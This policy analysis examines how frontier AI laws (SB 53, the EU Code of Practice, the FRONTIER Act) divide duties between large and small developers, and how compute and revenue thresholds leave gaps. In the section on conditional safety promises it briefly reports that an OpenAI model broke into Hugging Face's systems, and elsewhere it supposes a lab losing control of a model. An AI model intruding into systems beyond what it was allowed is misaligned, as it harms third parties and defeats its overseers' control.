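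Trade groups on both sides complained about the division of duties. ACT | The App Association, whose members make apps, objected that the third draft effectively held small firms to the same standards as large ones. A small firm that couldn't test its models to the standard of a leading scientific journal would have had to notify the EU's AI Office and negotiate an alternative. The group warned that this could discourage small firms from taking part. (Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the group's money, so the group's views may not be purely those of small firms.) The European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained instead that the final text would put a heavier regulatory burden on signatories, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

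Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Mistral signed too, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). Complaints about the rules are therefore a poor predictor of refusal to sign. Providers of general-purpose models have to obey the Act whether or not they sign, but the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while others could expect more inspections, so signing was probably the easier option for most large companies.

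No Chinese developer appears on either list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release models that Europeans can download, so the Code would be relevant to them. They may be absent more because they expect little enforcement from European officials than because they think the rules unfair.

### Pledges that cost less

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of chief executives agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that calls for four layers of safety controls from developers. It has no penalties or timetable. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

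Meta refused the demanding Code and wrote the undemanding accord. This fits the view that companies avoid cost and outside enforcement, but also the view that people accept rules more readily if they helped to make them. Because the accord and the Code differ in both how demanding they are and Meta's role in writing them, we can't tell from Meta's choice how much each view explains. Cost alone can't explain why Microsoft and Amazon signed the stricter Code and declined the looser accord. They may have had political reasons, or seen little value in a second promise.

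Six weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. Developers seem willing to sign texts like this whatever their rivals do, but a promise without penalties is so easy to make that signing it is little evidence of their willingness to carry a real burden.

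### Threats to leave

A developer that refused to obey a law would have to leave the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI worried that the draft would be technically impossible to follow.

Meta went further in 2024, when it withheld from the EU new models that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with European officials at the time was over using people's posts as training data. Meta's later Llama 4 licence also barred people and companies based in the EU from using those models, although they could still use products that others had built with them. So companies do sometimes hold models back, but in these cases they objected to what the rules required, and would presumably have objected just as much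 if every competitor had had the same duties.

### Who fought SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was much stricter than the law that replaced it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a way to shut them down, hire outside auditors, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

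The start-ups that the bill exempted were among its loudest opponents. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator sent legislators a letter signed by more than 100 young AI companies. The signers argued that people who misuse a model, not its developer, should be responsible for the harm. They also feared that the shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open models, because developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. Legislators later limited that duty to copies under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers of open models would stop sharing them, which would hurt universities and small companies most. Li had founded a start-up with money from the venture capital firm a16z, which campaigned hard against the bill.

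Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a large model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. This answered the claim that start-ups would have the duties themselves, but not their better argument that they depended on free models from Meta, which would have them. If Meta had stopped publishing Llama to avoid liability for other people's changes, a start-up with no legal duties could have lost its main product.

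If developers judged rules mainly by whether the rules treated them worse than others, the companies with duties would have opposed the bill and the exempt ones would have accepted it. The actual positions were more mixed:

| | Against SB 1047 | For it, or leaning that way |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to have duties | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic; Elon Musk, the head of xAI |
| Mostly exempt | Y Combinator's start-ups | The co-founder of Notion, a software company |

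Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although it still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous". OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. The bill would have put both companies in the same class, so its division of duties can't explain why they disagreed.

#### The governor's objection

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He criticised its focus on the largest models because it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on risk, and complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, whether or not anyone used it where mistakes were dangerous. He did not call the focus on the largest models unfair to their developers.

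Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, though SB 53 also leaves out smaller models. The focus on large models is therefore very unlikely to have been enough by itself to cause the veto. He may have found that focus tolerable in a law that mostly requires disclosure, or he may have cited it in 2024 as the most respectable of several reasons. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

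### Lighter duties, less opposition

The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the closest thing to an experiment in this record. SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties on anyone who trained a covered model, regardless of revenue. SB 53 exempts frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. This made the duties more unequal between companies with similar models, but the duties also became much cheaper to meet. If inequality had been the main reason large companies opposed SB 1047, their opposition should have grown under SB 53.

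Opposition from leading AI developers shrank with California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill outright. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies meet the state's rules by following equivalent federal or European ones, and after he signed the bill, both OpenAI and Meta commented on it favourably. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 lists of supporters and opponents, all the registered opponents were business associations, and Anthropic was the only leading developer on either side. However, companies can oppose a bill through their associations without being listed themselves.

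This comparison supports cost as the explanation, but other things had also changed by September 2025. A panel of experts appointed by the governor had recommended a similar approach. The EU's duties had taken effect, so large developers already had to do much of what SB 53 required. They may also have preferred a mild state law to the risk of a stricter one later.

#### The trade groups' complaint

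The clearest complaint about unequal treatment came from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In a joint letter, they told legislators that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They had a good point, which they supported by quoting a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that rules based on company size can miss small developers of risky models.

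It is harder to tell whether it was their real concern. They asked for a risk-based framework covering all frontier models. In the same letter, they also asked for smaller penalties, at least 60 days to correct violations before any punishment, more protection for trade secrets, and no special rules for whistleblowers. Each of these would help large developers even if small ones had the same duties.

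Legislators had already narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the outside audits that Illinois later required, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold gave more companies lighter duties, which is the opposite of what the three groups wanted. Opponents evidently did not share one idea of fairness, but many could agree on lower costs, and the changes they won mostly lowered costs.

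#### New York and Washington

Anthropic was more critical of New York's RAISE Act at first. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark worried that small companies might face fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. The sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies. The version the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the governor negotiated much lower fines and brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Clark's complaint was about fairness to other companies, which is unusual in this record but consistent with Anthropic's praise for the exemptions in SB 53.

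Anthropic wanted equal treatment among the largest developers. It told California's legislators that without a law, labs might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". A conditional cooperator would argue this way, but so would a company that already did most of what the law required and wanted its competitors to face the same costs.

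By the summer of 2026, each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for a federal law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That June, the Trump administration had effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one, without any general rule for when it would do so. Companies in that position have a strong reason to prefer written rules that bind everyone near the frontier, even strict ones. But a company that wants a federal law may not support a particular bill, and the FRONTIER Act would cost the largest developers far more than SB 53 does.

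#### Money in elections

Some of the industry has fought the state laws through elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main donors included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigns for a single, light national framework and paid for advertisements against Bores when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

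These sums are much larger than the likely cost of the duties. If compliance cost each developer $2 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, $125 million would cover ten large developers for more than six years. The donors therefore probably worried about more than the cost of writing safety frameworks. They may have feared stricter laws later, lawsuits, or different rules in each of the fifty states.

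Exempting start-ups did not satisfy a16z. It had asked for revenue thresholds, and SB 53 has one. The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, gave the law some credit for considering start-ups' needs but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. Legislators who exempt small companies to win their investors' support may therefore give up some safety without gaining much support.

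### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety frameworks are better evidence of conditional cooperation than their lobbying, because they describe what a company will do if its rivals are careless. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the plainest example. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It attached four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

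Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The clause is easier to defend if strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm once anyone can use an equally dangerous model without those limits. But if several companies had the same clause, each could cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework. But it was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, when it placed its Astra model in the highest category of hacking risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

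In that episode, OpenAI did the opposite of what the clause allows. It paused some of its frontier training, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If the monitoring added 20% to the cost of an entire $100 million training run, the extra $20 million would be ten times the hypothetical yearly cost of the legal duties. No rival had to do the same. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and another could have cost it far more than the pause. Three months later, it proposed common limits for all leading labs, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

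#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in making its promises conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, earlier versions of the policy always said that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

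Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Of the stricter measures it says: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix then lists three situations in which rivals' conduct would lead it to do more. The two strongest concern models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

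- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

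None of these promises requires a delay if even one careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten competitors, it falls to about 11%.

An exemption for smaller developers could most plausibly reduce a large developer's efforts by leaving it without evidence about its competitors. Anthropic's second promise applies only if it has "strong evidence" about every competitor near the frontier, and SB 53 requires no such evidence from a developer below its revenue threshold. If a developer in that class built a highly capable model and disclosed nothing about its safety, Anthropic could lack the evidence and so have no duty under that promise, even if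 the small developer was careful and nobody at Anthropic resented the exemption. Requiring the small developer to publish a short safety argument would be a small burden and could keep a much larger company's promise in force.

Anthropic made the change in February in response to what it expected rivals to do. Its policy describes a world in which responsible developers pause while others go ahead, but says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic's main rivals were large developers with the same legal duties, so it was objecting to how little the law required of everyone rather than to lighter rules for smaller developers.

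A pause would also have cost Anthropic a lot of money, and a company in that position may easily persuade itself that pausing alone would make the world less safe. That argument could still be right. ARI found that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and blamed the lack of an outside standard. Both conditional cooperation and ordinary commercial pressure could explain this pattern.

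Google has made the same general argument in less detail. Google DeepMind (2025) called model security a collective-action problem, because one company's protections benefit society much less if the rest of the field lacks them. The company has since revised its framework, most recently in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

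### Complaints across borders

American developers complain more about Chinese competitors than about small American ones. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that Chinese developers could benefit if each American state wrote its own AI rules, and asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also said that America could lose its lead in AI if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted text and American ones could not.

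The complaint is partly right, since no Chinese law requires Moonshot to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. But China requires security assessments for AI services offered to the public, and the United States has no equivalent. OpenAI's 2025 submission also used the comparison with China to ask for lighter duties in the United States. The submission therefore can't show whether OpenAI sincerely resented the rules or was only lobbying, and the same was true of the coal companies in the climate debate.

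In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of free riding by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use for distillation. It warned that models made this way might lack the original's safeguards. If that's correct, Anthropic pays for both the research and the safety work, while its competitors copy the results of the research. Anthropic responded by blocking accounts and calling for tighter export controls on chips, rather than loosening its own safeguards. Voters in the climate surveys similarly preferred putting pressure on a free rider over doing less themselves.

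Poorer countries mostly complain that others make the rules without them. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Few of those 118 have developers anywhere near the compute thresholds, so they have no heavy duties to refuse. But they could decide whether to adopt compatible rules and whether to host companies that want to avoid other countries' rules. In 2025 the UN's members agreed to set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in which every country can take part. This addresses the complaint about representation more than changing the thresholds would.

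### What studies of regulated firms have found

Research on other industries gives some reason to expect that fairness, mainly in how officials treat firms, affects how well they comply. In 1994 Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared Australian nursing homes' compliance across two inspections. Compliance improved by about two-fifths in homes whose inspectors had expressed disapproval but treated the managers with respect, and worsened by about as much where inspectors had treated the managers as bad people. The managers could not leave the scheme, so the difference showed in how well they complied. AI developers may react the same way, but the state AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured this.

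Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan's 2005 survey of 233 American firms about environmental enforcement comes closer to the question of unequal duties. It found that 89% could recall a penalty against another company, and 63% had acted on their own compliance after hearing of one. Most were already obeying the law, so the researchers concluded that such news worked less as a threat than as a reminder, and as reassurance that honest firms weren't foolish to comply. That resembles conditional cooperation, although the firms were describing their own motives and the competitors were breaking the law. Managers may be less angry at a competitor with a legal exemption, or angrier if they think it got the exemption by lobbying.

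Signing up is also a poor measure of effort. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry began after the Bhopal disaster. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme, apparently because nobody punished those who did nothing. The 21 signatories could also include firms that do little.

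There is therefore fairly good evidence that complaints about unequal duties have not yet kept many large AI companies out of voluntary schemes, and that cheaper duties reduce opposition. But this evidence can't show what managers privately think, since companies choose their public reasons to persuade. It also comes from perhaps a dozen companies, most of which would gain financially from the rule they call fair. There is almost no evidence about effort inside a company that has signed and complied on paper. A developer that resented its rivals' exemption could assign fewer people to testing, or stop a search for dangerous capabilities a week early, without changing its published framework.

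## How can duties be scaled without leaving dangerous gaps?

A law can spare small developers much of the expense of safety rules without letting them release more dangerous models. It has to cover those developers, but it can cut their paperwork or help pay for their tests. The American laws mostly leave small developers out instead, and some of the gaps come from easily overlooked details of wording.

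### Five developers under three laws

Consider five invented developers:

- A giant with $200 billion in yearly revenue has a leading model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- A laboratory with no revenue has spent $3 billion in three years and trained a model with 2 × 10^26.
- A start-up has distilled a model that nearly matches the leaders, using only 3 × 10^24.
- A conglomerate with $80 billion in revenue has trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25.
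- A small firm has downloaded an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and has fine-tuned it with another 10^22.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | All duties | All duties, including a licensed verifier | All duties for systemic risk |
| Laboratory | Incident reports; a short report if it releases the model | Much the same, with large fines | All duties for systemic risk, if it offers the model in Europe |
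| Start-up | None | None | Basic documents, unless the Commission designates the model |
| Conglomerate | None | None | All duties for systemic risk, unless it persuades the Commission otherwise |
| Fine-tuner | Probably none | Unclear | None as a model provider |

The laboratory resembles Safe Superintelligence. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post, criticized the June draft of the federal bill because such a company could train a frontier model and "wouldn't have to tell a soul". A sequel from the Canary Institute, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, welcomed the July bill as a fix. The fix is at best partial, because a laboratory without revenue would still have only the basic duties. The sequel also proposed extending the federal register to every frontier developer, so officials would at least know that the laboratory exists.

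The most serious gap is in the rules for the start-up, since criminals can choose the least guarded model. It used 3% of the American compute threshold, so it has no duties under either American text. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but this doesn't cover companies that make only smaller models. Europe could designate the start-up's model if officials noticed it in time. Until then, the conglomerate has far heavier duties in Europe than the start-up, even though the conglomerate's model is much weaker.

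#### Compute inherited from an earlier model

The fine-tuner's duties in California depend on how the law counts the original developer's compute. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier model's total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative. By that count, the firm has a frontier model. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and whether a company is one depends on the compute it has used itself, so the firm probably has no such duties.

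The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves more doubt about whether the firm is covered. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without specifying that the entity itself must have used all of it. If a court read the clause broadly, a late incident report could cost the firm up to $1 million a day, even though its fine-tuning cost about $14,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier.

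The narrow reading also has an odd result, because it can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another continues the training with 6 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.5 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model in California, but neither company used more than 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer. Two subsidiaries of one parent might also stay below the threshold by splitting the training, because SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A court might well treat them as a single developer if they had planned the split. In the EU, the second company would count as the provider of a new model, since it added more than a third of the original compute.

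Light fine-tuning is harder to cover. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one version of SB 1047 included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 3,000 times what the small firm used, and a compute threshold low enough to include this firm would also include many hobbyists.

It is better to place the duty on the original developer, which can test before release how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. The federal bill partly does this. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights or enabling a new kind of fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if the change requires a new risk assessment, and the developer must then publish a new report.

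### Less paperwork or less safety?

A law can reduce a smaller developer's paperwork by letting it write shorter reports, file them less often or fill in a standard form. It can also lower the safety standard, so that the developer may run fewer tests, use weaker safeguards, or release a model with a higher chance of causing a catastrophe. Laws often do both at once. For example, California's SB 53 does not require a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to write a safety framework, which saves the company some paperwork but also leaves it with no duty under the law to assess its models for catastrophic risk.

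Most arguments for easing small developers' duties, such as their lack of lawyers and money, justify only lighter paperwork or outside help. Lowering safety requirements is justified only if the model itself is less dangerous. SB 53 states that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A weak model needs fewer tests, whether a start-up or Google made it. A developer can also argue that its model adds little to what attackers can already download, but a large company like Amazon can make that argument about an open model as easily as a small company like Arcee can.

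The FRONTIER Act's standard for very large developers weighs a model's benefits against its risk. If Congress applied it to everyone, small developers would find it harder to meet. Suppose a large developer and a start-up have equally dangerous models, each with $50 million in expected harm, because one attacker could cause a catastrophe with either. The large developer's model brings its many customers $10 billion in benefits and the start-up's brings $20 million, so only the large developer passes. A fixed limit on risk would treat both alike and would prevent the large developer from using a dangerous model's popularity to justify it.

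#### How much lighter paperwork would save

Arnold and Bernardo, lawyers at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that a developer with several similar models could often cut paperwork by filing one set of documents for all of them. Rules meant to prevent a particular harm might still have to apply to each model, including distilled versions. The EU's Code of Practice makes a similar distinction for small companies.

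Reducing paperwork would save a limited amount. The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model at 10^24 operations costs €820,000, including €360,000 for paperwork. Cutting the paperwork cost by three-quarters would save €270,000, or about a third of the total, without dropping any tests. The App Association therefore has a fair objection to the Code when it argues that meeting the same testing standard can burden a small firm more than the forms do. Reports can also be shortened only so far, because outsiders can't check a test unless the developer explains how it ran it.

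### What each design would fix

Lighter paperwork also does nothing about the start-up in the example, because American law requires no paperwork from it. The table compares lighter paperwork with other designs, showing which would reach the laboratory, the start-up and the fine-tuner, the three developers that American law mostly misses.

| Design | Which missed developers it would reach | What it would add |
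|---|---|---|
| A few duties for every capable model | The start-up; perhaps the fine-tuner | A little work for many more companies |
| A dangerous-capability test | All three, if someone tests their models | Quick tests for many models, full tests for a few |
| More time for smaller developers | None | A period without checks |
| Shared or public testing | None by itself | Tens of millions of dollars a year in public money or fees |
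| Lighter paperwork, same safety standard | None by itself | Less evidence for outsiders |
| Liability or insurance | All three, but weakly if they have little money | Premiums and lawsuits |

Extra time, public testing and lighter paperwork make duties easier to bear, but to close the gaps, a legislature also has to apply the rules to more developers.

#### A few duties for everyone

Arnold and Bernardo proposed that a law could require some reporting from smaller developers without requiring the same evaluations as for larger ones. California considered covering models below SB 53's compute threshold, but legislators excluded them as one of several changes made to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

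The basic duties could be to report serious incidents, answer officials' questions, and publish a short argument for why each model is safe to release. If, for illustration, these duties cost each developer $50,000 a year, 100 developers would pay $5 million in total. A start-up that had raised $40 million would spend 0.125% of the money it had raised each year.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points to a weakness in the federal version of this design. The official who receives incident reports would have no power to demand documents, and the bill provides no money for the office. Only the licensed verifiers would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, and they would work for the roughly five very large developers. If the laboratory reported that it had lost control of a model, nobody would have a duty to pass the warning on. Congress could fix this by giving the official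 a budget, the power to ask questions and a duty to refer serious cases.

#### A test for dangerous capabilities

Arnold and Bernardo would combine a compute threshold, as a first filter, with capability tests, which follow risk more closely. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts with the usual 10^26 operations but calls for the regulator to adopt a capability-based definition in time. But the blueprint covers only developers that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The laboratory would qualify if it was still training on a large scale. The start-up would be exempt even under the new definition, unless the regulator dropped the spending test.

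To reach the start-up, somebody has to test models that use little compute. Take the earlier example, in which 1,970 smaller models got a quick screening. Suppose that 20 of them are dangerous, and that the screening catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag

(0.90 × 20) + (0.05 × 1,950) ≈ 116 models.

Fully testing the flagged models at $200,000 each would cost about $23 million, on top of $4 million for the screening, compared with $394 million to fully test all 1,970. But about five in six flagged models would be harmless, so a flag should lead to a full test rather than directly to the heaviest duties. The screening would also miss two dangerous models.

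Arnold and Bernardo acknowledged that capabilities are harder to define and measure than compute. Someone other than the developers would also have to repeat a sample of the screenings, in case small developers tested lazily.

#### More time

A legislature could give smaller developers more than the FRONTIER Act's 90 days to comply, much as the ozone treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years.

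Even a short delay in applying safety duties to start-ups could let a dangerous model out unchecked, because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three months. The delay does less harm if it applies only to documents. A start-up could have a year to write a full safety framework but would still have to test for the worst dangers before its first release.

#### Public testing

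Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to examine every covered developer itself, at least at first. This would include testing the models and continuously supervising the companies, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Institute for Law & AI. That would cover the 116 full tests in the example about four times over, although CAISI would have had other work to fund.

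Paying for safety tests doesn't guarantee that they happen. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before the evaluation was finished. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. If an overworked agency tested the biggest models first, small developers' models would be the most likely to be released without a finished evaluation.

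Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the government could probably keep the necessary expertise but not test every developer continuously as their number grows. It proposes letting accredited private verifiers take on some of the work later, while the government keeps a permanent share. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a very large developer would retain a single verifier "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A verifier that depends on the developer for its next contract has some reason to be lenient, even if it risks losing its licence.

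Large developers could pay for the public tests through an arrangement resembling the ozone treaty's fund. The federal bill would already charge them a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. If ten of them split the $23 million annual cost equally, each would pay $2.3 million a year. They would dislike paying to test their rivals' models, but they have complained that careless rivals undermine their own precautions, and this would be a fairly cheap remedy.

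#### Liability and insurance

Liability needs no size threshold, because a developer pays according to the harm its model causes. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argued in the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025) that liability suits a field with so much uncertainty and is compatible with innovation if lawmakers define it well. They also warned against safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, and said that insurance should add to clear liability instead of replacing it.

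The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Take the earlier $1 million test that lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. A giant that would have to pay for all the damage saves $5 million by running the test, so it runs it. A start-up with $40 million would be bankrupt long before it had paid, so the test saves it only

0.0005 × $40 million = $20,000,

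and it has no financial reason to spend $1 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability therefore puts the least pressure on the developers that size-based laws already exempt.

Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would lose money if the start-up were careless and could require the test as a condition of cover. But with $1 billion of cover, the test would save the insurer only $500,000, which is less than the test costs. Cover would have to reach $2 billion for the test to pay for itself. Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they might charge more than a start-up could afford or refuse to insure it. Victims would also find it hard to prove which open model an attacker had used. Liability is worth having alongside the other duties, but it is a weak substitute for testing small developers' models.

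### Who moves the line

Any list of covered developers goes out of date, and legislators have been reluctant to let officials correct it. A version of SB 1047 would have let a new state office reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer, but the legislature removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. A 2025 federal bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could have put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

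For California's first round of recommendations, the state's Department of Technology said on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. About six months after that deadline, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. The department can still consider the disclosure, but no one could comment in time on what it means for the threshold.

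Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expected some models above the threshold to turn out harmless and some below it to become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials correct only the first kind of error, by raising the thresholds. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommended letting officials lower the compute threshold instead. That would address the more dangerous error, but officials could then never exempt a whole group of harmless models.

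A threshold that can move both ways seems better, with limits on how far it moves. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, a threshold meant to stay at that ability has to fall by a factor of

2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5

each year. Starting from 10^26, it would be at 4 × 10^25 after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. A legislature could let officials change the threshold by up to a factor of three a year in either direction, and keep larger changes for itself. Officials could then keep up with the technology, and companies would know the most that could change before their next model.

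Arnold and Bernardo recognised that legislators fear an agency will slowly extend its powers, for instance from extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. They proposed a purpose clause that would limit new coverage to the most advanced models in some field or models that substantially increase a named risk. Such a clause could cover the start-up's model but would not cover the conglomerate's. They also recommended regular reviews, public comment, and enough money and expertise for the responsible agency.

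Companies need notice of a change, but a long notice period delays safeguards while models improve. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, and a developer newly classified as large would then have 90 days to comply. If Congress allowed officials to lower thresholds on the same timetable, the first new framework would appear about nine months after the decision. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow more than fivefold in that time.

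The safety standard can follow a different rule from the coverage threshold. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, the regulator could adjust which developers are covered, but it could never lower the required margin of safety once set. Better methods might let developers drop a particular test if the public stayed as well protected. But a mistaken standard would be hard to undo. The plan allows a complete reset only after nine years, when the whole law would expire unless Congress renewed it.

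### Moving up and down

Developers can also change class without any change in the law. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trains one and then returns to smaller models stays in the class. This adds little burden, because most of the duties concern frontier models. Membership in the large class can change from year to year. A company with $510 million in revenue in 2027 and $490 million in 2028 would be large in 2028 but not in 2029, and could drop its safety framework after a year.

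Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold would prevent companies from repeatedly moving in and out of the class. For example, a company could join the class at $500 million and leave only after two years below $400 million. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals already change more slowly than yearly revenue, but the test applies every month, so a company close to a threshold could still go back and forth. The bill's 90-day grace period starts when a developer "first qualifies", so a company that left the class and returned apparently wouldn't get it again.

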